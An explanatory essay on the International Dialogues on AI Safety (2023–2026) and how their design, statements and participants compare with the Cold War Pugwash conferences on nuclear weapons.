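# AI safety dialogues modeled on the Pugwash conferences, 2023–2026

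## How the Cold War Pugwash conferences worked

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers that science has helped to create. They began in 1957, when Soviet and Western scientists had only just resumed contact after Stalin's death, and they continue today. The 63rd international conference took place in Hiroshima in November 2025. Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers in artificial intelligence have held similar meetings, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), to discuss the extreme risks of their own field. They had met five times by April 2026. Hosts and commentators often compare IDAIS with Pugwash. For example, Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* begins an account of the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice, with the story of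 the Cold War scientists.

The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, warn against treating Pugwash as a single thing. It was a series of conferences, a committee that ran them and, by the early 1970s, some thirty national groups. It had no formal members, and anyone who had attended a conference was a "Pugwashite".

### From the manifesto to the first meeting

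On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died from the radiation. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born British physicist who had worked on the American wartime bomb project, studied Japanese measurements from the boat and concluded that the bomb had produced far more radioactive fallout than officials had let the public believe. He published the finding over the British government's objections and kept the philosopher Bertrand Russell informed. Rotblat (1998) recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that Russell gave a radio talk on the danger in December 1954 and then set out to get eminent scientists to sign a joint warning. Albert Einstein agreed at once. In April 1955 Russell learned of Einstein's death from the captain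 of a flight to Paris, and found Einstein's signature waiting at his hotel.

Russell presented the text, now known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, at a press conference in London on 9 July 1955. It had eleven signatories. Russell had wanted a balance of left and right and had approached scientists in the Soviet Union, China and India, but none of them signed. The only signatory from a communist country was the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. The signatories wrote that they spoke "as human beings" and promised to say nothing that would appeal to one bloc more than the other. They called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert a nuclear war.

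That meeting took two more years to arrange. Russell planned it for New Delhi in December 1956, with the support of the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, but cancelled it when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out. The organisers then took up an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist. Within days of the manifesto, Eaton had offered to pay for a conference at his house in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia fishing village where he was born. The scientists met there from 7 to 10 July 1957. Russell was too frail to travel and sent a recorded message.

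Accounts of the attendance differ. Gardels writes of "thirty or so scientists". Zaidi (2023), in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, counts 23 participants, most of them scientists. Rotblat, who helped run the meeting, gives 22 scientists from ten countries. The closing statement, which Pugwash (1957) released on 11 July, has 20 names under it, from the same ten countries: six from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two from Britain, and one each from China, France, Poland, Austria, Australia and Canada.

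The best figure is 22 scientists from ten countries, though there is some doubt about who counted as a scientist. Kraft and Sachse also give 22, but they include four from the Soviet Union, while the statement names three. The fourth was probably the interpreter. Anne Eaton (1957), who acted as hostess, wrote to her father that four Soviets had flown in from Moscow. The organisers also listed the British physicist Eric Burhop as staff, because Russell feared that his far-left reputation would damage the project. Only five of the twenty signatories came from communist countries.

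### The rules and the reasons for them

People came to Pugwash as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", in Rotblat's words, which Kraft and Sachse quote from a 1962 report. The Canadian Pugwash Group describes this as a basic rule in *Forums and Conferences*. Unlike a delegate, who has to defend a position that somebody else has written, an individual can suggest a compromise or concede a technical point without committing a government to anything.

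The founders also thought that scientists were especially suited to such talks. About 70 per cent of those at the first meeting were physicists who knew one another's work. The organisers had thought the meeting more likely than not to break up in disagreement, and Rotblat believes that this professional trust held it together. Kraft and Sachse are more sceptical. On their account, the leaders knew that scientists could not set aside their national loyalties, and posturing along bloc lines was a constant feature of the conferences. They call the "common language of science" a myth, but an indispensable one, because it gave people a reason to attend and to return after a quarrel. Rotblat described the 1959 discussions at Baden, near Vienna, as "very heated".

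Sessions took place behind closed doors under what is now called the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This was meant to protect speakers who departed from the official line, above all from trouble at home. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, describes the meetings as "private, but not secret". Outsiders could learn that a conference had happened and who had attended, because Rotblat later published full lists of participants.

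Much of the value came from conversations outside the sessions, and the organisers planned for them. Zaidi traces this style to gatherings of intellectuals that Eaton had hosted at the same house, with croquet, boating, fireside chats and meals in a converted lobster-packing shed. Later conferences moved to good hotels and lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers beforehand and discussed them in plenary sessions, much as at an academic conference, but the organisers also set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and arranged banquets, picnics and concerts. After a workshop in Geneva, Pugwash (1979) said in its newsletter that participants' private discussions were often as important as the written report.

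From December 1957, a Continuing Committee of five decided who was eminent enough, independent enough and tolerable enough to the other side to be invited. Its members were Russell, Rotblat, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. The committee met two or three times a year and also chose the place and programme. In 1958 it grew to nine, with three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1962 those three countries had two seats each, and one seat each went to Eastern Europe, Western Europe, and India or Japan. Rotblat was Secretary General from 1959 to 1973 and held much of the power.

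Attendance was by invitation only, often on a word-of-mouth recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. This was elitist, but it also had a defensive purpose. In 1950s America, anyone who discussed disarmament with Soviet scientists risked being called a communist or a dupe, so the American and British organisers looked for Western participants from across the political spectrum. Where they could, they invited people with ties to the establishment, who made the charge less plausible and could also carry ideas into government.

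Scientists needed other ways to keep in touch between the yearly conferences. In 1958 the committee asked them to form national groups. Ten existed by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each ran its own activities at home, and sent the committee a yearly report and a yearly payment. The newsletter that Rotblat edited printed news from the Australian and Czechoslovak groups (Pugwash, 1964). Committee members also kept in touch with each other by letter, by telephone and in private conversations at scientific meetings. They deliberately kept Pugwash informal, and repeatedly refused to register it as a non-governmental organisation because they feared losing independence and the ability to react quickly in a crisis. Pugwash registered with the United Nations only in 1991.

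The original format became harder to sustain as the conferences grew. The 1977 anniversary conference in Munich had 223 participants from 47 countries, ten times as many as had met in Nova Scotia and too many to work through a technical problem in a few days. The committee had begun to address this in 1961 by making working groups a routine part of each conference; study groups and symposia followed later in the decade. According to the encyclopedia article *Pugwash Conferences*, the annual conference eventually had 150 to 250 participants, while workshops and study groups on single subjects had twenty to fifty. The small meetings allowed closer analysis, and participants could then pass the findings to officials they knew.

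Public statements required the most care. The first conference split into three committees, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibility of scientists, and unanimously adopted a joint text. In it, the scientists admitted that their political opinions were as diverse as other people's and that this made it difficult to agree on a statement about controversial matters. They also tried to avoid stressing technical points that would be unwelcome to one bloc. The participants in the third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, went further. After several drafts and much argument, they presented the Vienna Declaration, a six-page programme, to an audience of 10,000.

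Such texts never became Pugwash's main work. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1981) told readers that meeting reports gave the views of the individuals present, and that only the Council or its Executive Committee occasionally issued official statements. Much of the rest was never printed. The committee kept cursory minutes, and its members preferred to settle sensitive matters by telephone or in person, which protected participants but left historians with few records.

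A dispute with Eaton shows why the leaders rarely took public positions. In September 1959 Eaton urged them to immediately endorse the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch replied that the conferences depended on "self-restraint in public statements", especially when a statement might seem to support one side. Zaidi documents how the relationship then worsened. Eaton was publicly attacking American foreign policy while presenting the scientists' conferences as part of his own programme, and the Ford Foundation had declined to fund Pugwash, partly because it looked too political. Eaton was a donor whose well-known views now threatened the neutrality of the meetings, and in 1960 the American committee members wrote to major newspapers to say that he would attend only as a guest from then on.

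### Where practice departed from the rules

The rule that participants represented only themselves was weakest on the Soviet side, as Lüscher (2020) shows in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, using the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The party leadership approved the group that went to Nova Scotia in 1957. The chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior official of the Academy, led the group, and its other members were Skobel'tsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin, and Vladimir Pavlichenko. Pavlichenko was officially the interpreter but was watching the meeting for the KGB. Rotblat shared a car with him on the way and guessed his role after about half an hour. At the first session, Pavlichenko added party propaganda to his translation of Topchiev's remarks. Rabinowitch, who had grown up speaking Russian, pointed this out to him and gave the correct version.

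Before each conference the Soviet participants received written directives. The directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, ran to twelve pages and covered almost every topic that might come up, including an opening statement that linked the Sputnik satellite with the danger of nuclear war. For the Austrian conference later that year, the scientists were ordered to get the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. Afterwards they reported to the Academy. Scientists from China and Czechoslovakia worked under similar controls.

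It is harder to establish how much the party's directives affected the discussions. Lüscher cautions that they reveal the party's intentions better than the scientists' freedom of action. The reports are also biased, because their writers needed to show that they had held the party line. After the 1960 Moscow conference, the public statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the internal Soviet report described arguments with the Americans from the start. Neither account was impartial. Rotblat remembered a few Soviet participants whose job was plainly to push the party line, but said the majority behaved as genuine scientists. He also recalled that Topchiev once asked the committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow, lost because Rotblat objected, and then took him aside to thank him. Topchiev understood that Pugwash would be useless to both sides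 if the West stopped believing in it. This is one man's recollection from forty years later, but it fits the archival evidence that Topchiev was a loyal party member who also wanted Pugwash to survive.

The Soviet scientists' closeness to power compromised them but also made them valuable. At Lac Beauport the physicist Leo Szilard suggested unofficial disarmament talks between ten or fifteen Americans and Soviets. Topchiev took the idea home, won the support of the head of the Soviet atomic programme and wrote to Khrushchev in June 1958. The party leadership approved it on 17 June. No such meeting took place that year, but one followed the Moscow conference in 1960 and grew into a regular Soviet–American study group on disarmament. Western Pugwashites, by contrast, could criticise their governments openly, but officials often distrusted them, and they had to rely on better-connected colleagues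 to get a hearing. Kraft and Sachse regard this asymmetry as both a permanent division in Pugwash and the source of its usefulness, since it gave Western governments a possible route to the Kremlin.

In the early 1960s those governments began to send scientific and policy advisers to the conferences, and people close to power such as Henry Kissinger, Jerome Wiesner and Solly Zuckerman took part. Officials in London also offered Rotblat unsolicited advice on whom to invite and what line to take. He ignored it, and years later came across a letter in which a Foreign Office official complained of the difficulty of getting him "to pay any attention to what we think". Both blocs tried to steer the meetings, but the Soviet authorities could choose their own participants, while the British had to lobby a private citizen.

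### Track II and Track 1.5

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, people from rival countries discuss matters their governments deal with, without a government mandate. Because the participants can't commit their states to anything, they can explore ideas more easily, but those ideas are harder to turn into policy. A Track 1.5 dialogue is also unofficial but includes some serving officials, who can report back directly. They speak less freely because they have positions to protect.

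Historians usually classify Pugwash as Track II. The label fits the Western scientists of 1957 well but fits their Soviet colleagues poorly, who travelled with twelve pages of instructions and so had a mandate of a kind. The 1960 Moscow conference was arguably Track 1.5, since the Soviet group included Vasilii Emel'ianov, the serving chairman of the state committee on atomic energy. Pugwash now uses both terms for its meetings. The classification depends on who attends, so it can change from one meeting to the next or differ between the two sides at the same meeting.

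### The design in six features

Any dialogue of this type has to settle six matters. Cold War Pugwash settled them as follows.

- Convener: a small committee of scientists from both blocs, using private money and wary of any donor with a public cause.
- Participants: eminent scientists, mostly physicists at first, who came by personal invitation and nominally as individuals; advisers and officials joined later.
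- Privacy: closed sessions without attribution, at meetings whose existence was public.
- Output: occasional joint statements, with many of the papers and most of the conversation left unpublished.
- Route to government: personal contacts, short and supervised on the Soviet side, longer and less certain on the Western side.
- Continuity: yearly conferences, smaller meetings on single subjects, and national groups and a standing committee that kept working in between.

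## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: origin and procedure

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). All four also attended the fifth meeting, in April 2026.

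FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation, organised and ran the first meeting. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, it said the purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, to inform talks between governments, and to prepare further cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. The meeting was well timed to inform those talks, since IDAIS lists it under 31 October and the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park the next day. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Gardels places them at Bletchley, probably because the two events were so close in time.

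Four more meetings had followed by April 2026.

| Place | Dates | Partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Ditchley Foundation | A shared view of extreme AI risk |
| Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | None named by IDAIS | Red lines for AI development |
| Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
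| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control |
| Royal Society, London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Often, a participant already led the partner institution. Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley, Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin initiative, had signed the three previous statements. IDAIS names no partner for Beijing, but three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with state funding, signed the statement there.

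Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the first meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which now runs the series. SAIF began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning it operated under FAR.AI's legal status until it had its own. On 1 May 2025, FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that SAIF had obtained US charitable status and now worked independently. The first three meetings therefore took place while SAIF was part of FAR.AI, and those in Shanghai and London after it had become independent. The two organizations remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

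### The 2023 design guide

Heide also co-wrote a manual for organisers of such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it on the date that IDAIS gives for the Ditchley meeting. The manual describes a meeting very like IDAIS. It would deal with catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. People from American and Chinese institutions would attend, most of them with a technical background, and none would officially represent a government.

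There was little direct experience to learn from, and the three admit that their own was limited. They drew on handbooks by Track II diplomacy practitioners, their knowledge of AI governance, and three precedents found in what they call a non-systematic search. The handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups within one country, so their advice may not apply to a dispute about technology. One precedent, a workshop series that has brought together Eastern and Western experts on AI ethics since 2019, does not focus on catastrophic risk.

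Guest and colleagues give Pugwash the most attention because it seemed the closest match and has the richest literature. Funding from Cyrus Eaton damaged the conferences' credibility in the United States, so they advise organisers to find funders with no party allegiance and no reputation as hawks or doves. They add that neutrality is hard to achieve even then, since some critics thought Pugwash too friendly to communism and others thought it too hostile. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance because it feared attacks over contact with communists, and visa problems kept some invited scientists at home. Guest and colleagues would copy Pugwash's cooperative scientific spirit and its busy social programme.

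The remaining precedent is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists wrote safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted its recommendations. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that the technical sessions, for example on creating organisms unable to survive outside a laboratory, had kept the scientists engaged. But Asilomar offers little evidence about talks between rivals. Guest and colleagues counted 139 participants, of whom only twelve came from institutions in countries not allied with the United States, including five in the Soviet Union and six in neutral Switzerland.

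They conclude from this material that the meeting should feel like working on a problem together, not negotiating. Technical questions suit this approach because they more often have right answers, and people who have solved one together may find it easier to discuss policy later. Facilitators should ask open questions, point out when two people are talking past each other and be candid about their own motives. One practitioner of Track II diplomacy recalled a deadlock in which each side believed that its own politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. He broke it by pointing this out. When a full session gets stuck, a working group may do better. The same practitioner suggested that Indian and Pakistani submariners might agree where a larger group from the two countries could not.

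Participants should also know how little influence some of them have. A scientist may sincerely support a safety measure that her employer then ignores, and colleagues who overestimated her power may conclude that she deceived them.

The guide gives arguments for both sides of several choices. People from third countries make a meeting look less like a contest between the United States and China, but most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so adding them can make the Chinese participants feel outnumbered. Among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, only India is neither one of these two powers nor a clear American ally. Another choice is whether to invite the same people again to deepen trust or new people to widen the network. The guide is firm that nobody should reveal who said what, but much less definite about hiding who attended. Secrecy protects participants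 from political attack, but it also prevents the meeting from benefiting from their reputations. The guide suggests naming only those who gain from being named.

Guest and colleagues warn that a badly run dialogue can do harm. It may make powerful AI sound so impressive that participants go home wanting to build it faster, a reaction they say they and their acquaintances have repeatedly seen. To limit this, they would keep military uses such as cyberattacks largely off the agenda, because talk of national security encourages each side to think about winning. Attending may also damage participants' standing at home, where critics can accuse them of consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission, and then listen to them less about safety. Researchers may also reveal how to make AI systems more capable, which could speed up the field, spread dangerous knowledge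 and frighten employers into keeping their staff away. Guest and colleagues think this last danger is modest, since a researcher who wants to share such an insight can already publish it.

IDAIS follows much of this advice and ignores some of it. The guide recommends meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but IDAIS has met twice in China, twice in England and once in Italy, so the Chinese and Western sides have in effect taken turns as host. IDAIS publishes the names of those who sign its statements. In London it discussed cyberattacks, concentrating on non-state attackers to make the subject safer to discuss.

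### How explicit the Pugwash link is

Heide's co-authorship shows that SAIF's future director had studied Pugwash closely by the time of the first meeting, but not that the conveners chose it as their model. No known statement by SAIF or any of the four says that they did. The closest passage in the series' own texts is in the Beijing statement, which says that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Pugwash would be an obvious example of such coordination, but so would official scientific talks or the arms control treaties, and IDAIS's page on its first four meetings does not name Pugwash.

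Outsiders have invoked the Pugwash model much more directly. In mid-2023, a few months before the Ditchley meeting, Slaughter and Chehadé's *AI's Pugwash Moment* called for a gathering on that pattern. It proposed a broader assembly than the one at Ditchley, with philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent as well as scientists, to agree on a framework for governing AI.

Gardels applied the comparison to IDAIS itself after the Venice meeting. He argued that in both cases the scientists who founded a technology came to fear it more than the people scaling it up, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know it from the inside have the moral weight to correct the balance. Gardels was a host of the meeting, as co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, the partner in Venice. The word "disinterested" fits AI scientists less well than he suggests, because several signatories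 of the IDAIS statements lead or work for companies that build advanced AI.

The remaining evidence is that the two series resemble each other. Both bring scientists from rival powers to private meetings in pleasant places, under eminent conveners from both sides. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because the practitioners' handbooks that Guest and colleagues consulted recommend much the same things for Track II talks of any kind: shared meals, comfortable venues, and well-connected participants who speak for themselves. An organiser could arrive at most of the IDAIS format without knowing about Pugwash. IDAIS can fairly be called a Pugwash-like dialogue, but the evidence does not show that its founders set out to copy Pugwash.

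### From the first session to the officials

The organisers have described the Venice meeting in the most detail. According to IDAIS, the scientists spent the first day discussing the nature of the risks and strategies to counter them. Sessions covered early-warning thresholds, verification, international governance and AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. These discussions formed the basis of a consensus statement. On the second day, policymakers and other experts joined them, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The scientists presented the statement, and the whole group discussed how governments might put it into practice.

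FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives the dates of the event as 6–8 September, a day shorter than in the organisers' own record. It describes the first half as mainly devoted to developing the statement.

This order lets the scientists argue over the wording with no policymaker there to impress or embarrass, an advantage the organisers do not spell out. By the time policymakers arrive, the participants have a common position. A meeting can therefore begin as Track II and become close to Track 1.5 on a later day. The boundary is not strict, however. Robinson joined on the second day as one of the people receiving the statement, and she also signed it. Heide, McGurk, two SAIF researchers and the president of the Berggruen Institute signed it too. The organisers thus put their names to the result of the discussion. The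 2023 guide permits something like this, since it cites advice that a facilitator should be impartial between the participants but need not hide a firm opinion.

Other meetings followed a similar sequence. In Beijing the scientists held technical and governance discussions and agreed their statement on the first day, then met senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. According to IDAIS, which hosted them, the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. In Shanghai the scientists also took their statement to senior officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies after their technical discussions. London may have been different. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes three days in which scientists and governance experts drafted and signed a statement together, and does not mention a session with officials.

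Neither IDAIS nor FAR.AI explains in these accounts who writes the first draft or how the group settles disputes over wording. A single day, as in Beijing, leaves little time to agree on a text, so somebody probably brings a draft or at least an outline, and whoever does so has considerable influence over the result. Guest and colleagues anticipated this problem and wanted organisers to bring concrete proposals but let participants reshape them, because a dialogue works best when people feel they have created its conclusions together.

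Language is another difficulty, since every statement appears in English and Chinese. Tsinghua AIR published both versions of the London statement, labelling the English as the original and the Chinese as the official translation, but they differ in places. Near the end, the English version gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", and the Chinese version gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English definition of a non-state actor covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese definition covers anyone who acts without a government's authorisation. These differences do not affect the recommendations, but Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to prepare shared glossaries, partly because subtle mistranslations of Chinese documents seem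 to have misled American readers about China's AI policy before.

### The cost of a signed statement

All five meetings ended in a public statement. Pugwash issued such statements only occasionally, and IDAIS also departs from its own director's early advice. The 2023 guide only suggests that organisers consider a readout, a short public summary of the discussion. According to the guide, most of a dialogue's influence was likely to come from participants speaking privately to their own organisations. A readout can record disagreements or list questions that need more research, whereas a consensus statement can include only what everyone is willing to sign.

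A text signed by well-known American and Chinese scientists is still useful. Developers in each country may neglect safety because they assume the other side will do nothing. The signatures make that assumption harder to defend, because each side can see that the other's experts are worried and knows that its own experts' worry is visible too. An anonymous summary would do this less well. The text also gives the scientists something specific to show officials. Zhang told FAR.AI after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as references in making policy, though he is a convener and gave no examples.

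Drafting a joint text takes time and makes participants less frank. It is a form of negotiation, which Guest and colleagues hoped to avoid. A participant who tries out an unpopular idea in the morning may have to argue against it when it appears in the draft that afternoon, or may decide not to mention it at all. The risk is probably greater for the Chinese participants, who on average have closer ties to their government and, according to the guide, may be limited in what they can say. Rabinowitch urged self-restraint in public statements because he had a similar worry about the private talks at Pugwash.

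Outsiders cannot measure how much candour IDAIS has lost, because they cannot compare what participants said with what they signed. But the statements are mostly specific, which is some evidence that the search for consensus did not strip them of content. Signatories could easily have objected to two passages, for example. The Venice statement calls for research funds that would eventually equal a third of what the world spends on AI research and development, and the London statement predicts that attackers with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

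The pressure to agree is easier to see in what the texts leave out. Neither the Venice nor the London statement mentions American restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China, one of the main disputes between the two countries. The London statement describes cyberattacks as a "common threat" from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, but does not discuss how the American and Chinese governments might use the same tools against each other. A three-day meeting has to limit its subject, which may explain these omissions, but they are also what one would expect in a text that has to be acceptable in both countries.

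People who sign the same statement may also find, when they work out the details, that they meant different things by it. Guest and colleagues discuss a survey in which 98 per cent of 51 experts supported measures such as outside audits of powerful models. The researchers who ran the survey suspected that the experts agreed partly because the wording was abstract. All the respondents seem to have been Western, so Guest and colleagues proposed that dialogues find out whether Chinese experts agree and then make the measures more concrete. An IDAIS statement is a good way to establish whether Chinese experts support a measure, but it is less suited to working out the details.

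Participants may be able to attend and speak without signing, which would relieve some of the pressure on them. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai but does not list him among that meeting's signatories. The same is true of Zhang in Venice. However, the lists may be incomplete, since Zhang was one of the conveners.

The statements were probably worth their drawbacks in the first years, when it was still news that senior scientists in China and the West shared these fears. Each further declaration of shared concern adds less. Questions such as how one country could check another's safety tests require patient technical work, in which somebody usually has to concede a point. Conceding is easier when the participants don't have to issue a public statement at the end of the meeting. Pugwash dealt with this by moving much of its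 detailed work into small workshops and study groups. SAIF has begun to build something comparable, but staffed by its own employees.

### Pace and permanent staff

IDAIS held its five meetings in just under thirty months. The first two gaps between meetings were four and six months, and the next two were about ten and nine. Pugwash met about as often, holding four conferences by the end of 1959 and then roughly one a year.

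Pugwash and IDAIS differ more in how they are run between meetings. In Pugwash's early years, the scientists did most of the organising themselves, through the committee and the national groups. IDAIS has no national groups and relies on a professional staff, including three people FAR.AI describes in its profiles *Fynn Heide*, *Conor McGurk* and *Lilian Hughes*. Heide, the executive director, had researched Chinese technology policy at several institutes. McGurk, the managing director, had led a team of engineers at Meta, and Hughes, the head of events, had produced events for the Alan Turing Institute in London.

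The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) describes IDAIS as its flagship programme and says it also does research on AI governance, runs workshops and advises other non-profits. Some of this research bears directly on the dialogues. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a notice from a programme that places trainee researchers with mentors, lists projects on possible agreements between the United States and China, ways to verify them, and further topics on which China and the West could coordinate. A newer notice with the same title lists more practical projects, including procedures for Chinese and Western institutions to recognise each other's safety tests and share the evidence securely, as well as communication channels and joint investigations for use after a serious AI incident. The mentor is Yawen Duan, who came to SAIF from Concordia AI, where he led work on a risk management framework published jointly with the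 Shanghai AI Laboratory.

A staff of this kind can prepare a meeting far more thoroughly than busy professors can, and it can keep working on a proposal after the meeting. It also shifts some of the power to the organisation that employs it. On Pugwash's committee, Soviet scientists soon had as many seats as the Americans or the British. The IDAIS conveners are evenly divided between China and the West, but an American charity employs the staff. Chinese partner institutes and researchers with experience in China partly offset this, but they do not give the Chinese side a formal share in running the organisation like the one Topchiev and Skobel'tsyn had in Pugwash.

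## Who takes part

IDAIS publishes no attendance lists. The names under each statement are the best guide to who takes part, but signatories and attendees can differ. Tsinghua AIR, in its Chinese account of the first meeting, reports that more than twenty scientists and governance experts came to Ditchley and that only some of them signed. It also dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, so 31 October, the date IDAIS gives, must be when the statement came out. CHAI's press release of 31 October, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), also says the meeting took place "earlier this month".

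Some people may also have signed without attending. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the Venice statement. But the organisers name only Bengio and Yao as Turing Award winners who gathered there, so Hinton was probably absent.

The statements from the first four meetings carry 19, 24, 31 and 32 names, a total of 106 signatures from 58 people. A separate directory on the IDAIS site lists 20, 25 and 33 signatories for the first three meetings. It adds McGurk at Ditchley and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley specialist in computer security, in Venice. Zhang probably did sign in Venice, since Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) also places him there. The table below uses the names printed under the statements. It ends with Shanghai because, for London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts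 and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) identifies the four conveners as signatories but refers to the others only as "numerous other" researchers.

| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| *By place of work* | | | | |
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
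| Britain | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| *By role* | | | | |
| Scientists at universities and research institutes | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Company leaders and staff | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Governance scholars and people from non-profits | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Former officials and judges | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Staff of state, standards and international bodies | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Organisers and hosts | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

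Place of work means the country of a person's main employer, because IDAIS does not give nationalities. Some people fit two roles. Tang Jie, who is chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, counts as company staff because IDAIS lists the Zhipu post first. IDAIS gives no post for Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel, so their places in the table are based on their known careers. Someone else might reasonably classify three or four people differently, but this would not change the broad picture.

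### How the mix changed

The number of signatories grew from 19 at Ditchley to 32 in Shanghai, but the number of scientists among them barely changed, from 13 to 12. Besides the conveners and Hinton, the scientists include Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Several of the Chinese scientists work at institutes that depend on state money, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Not all signatories are eminent. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, has signed three of the four statements.

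Most of the newcomers work on policy. The governance scholars include Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua. The group was largest in Shanghai, where Gao Qiqi of Fudan University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge joined them. Venice had the most former officials. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed there, as did Mary Robinson and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who now leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

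A few signatories worked for the state when they signed. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, ran Singapore's AI safety institute. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, both work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. IDAIS can therefore come close to a Track 1.5 dialogue even before it presents a statement to officials. But nobody on the four lists held a post in the American government, an imbalance similar to that of Cold War Pugwash.

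The share of signatories based in China depended mainly on the venue. It was about a fifth at Ditchley, just over half in Beijing, a third in Venice and almost half in Shanghai. Over the four meetings, people based in China provided 43 of the 106 signatures, more than those based in any other country. Their share rises to 47 per cent if the organisers and hosts in the table, none of whom was based in China, are excluded. The balance was more even than at the first Pugwash conference, where five of the twenty signatories came from communist countries.

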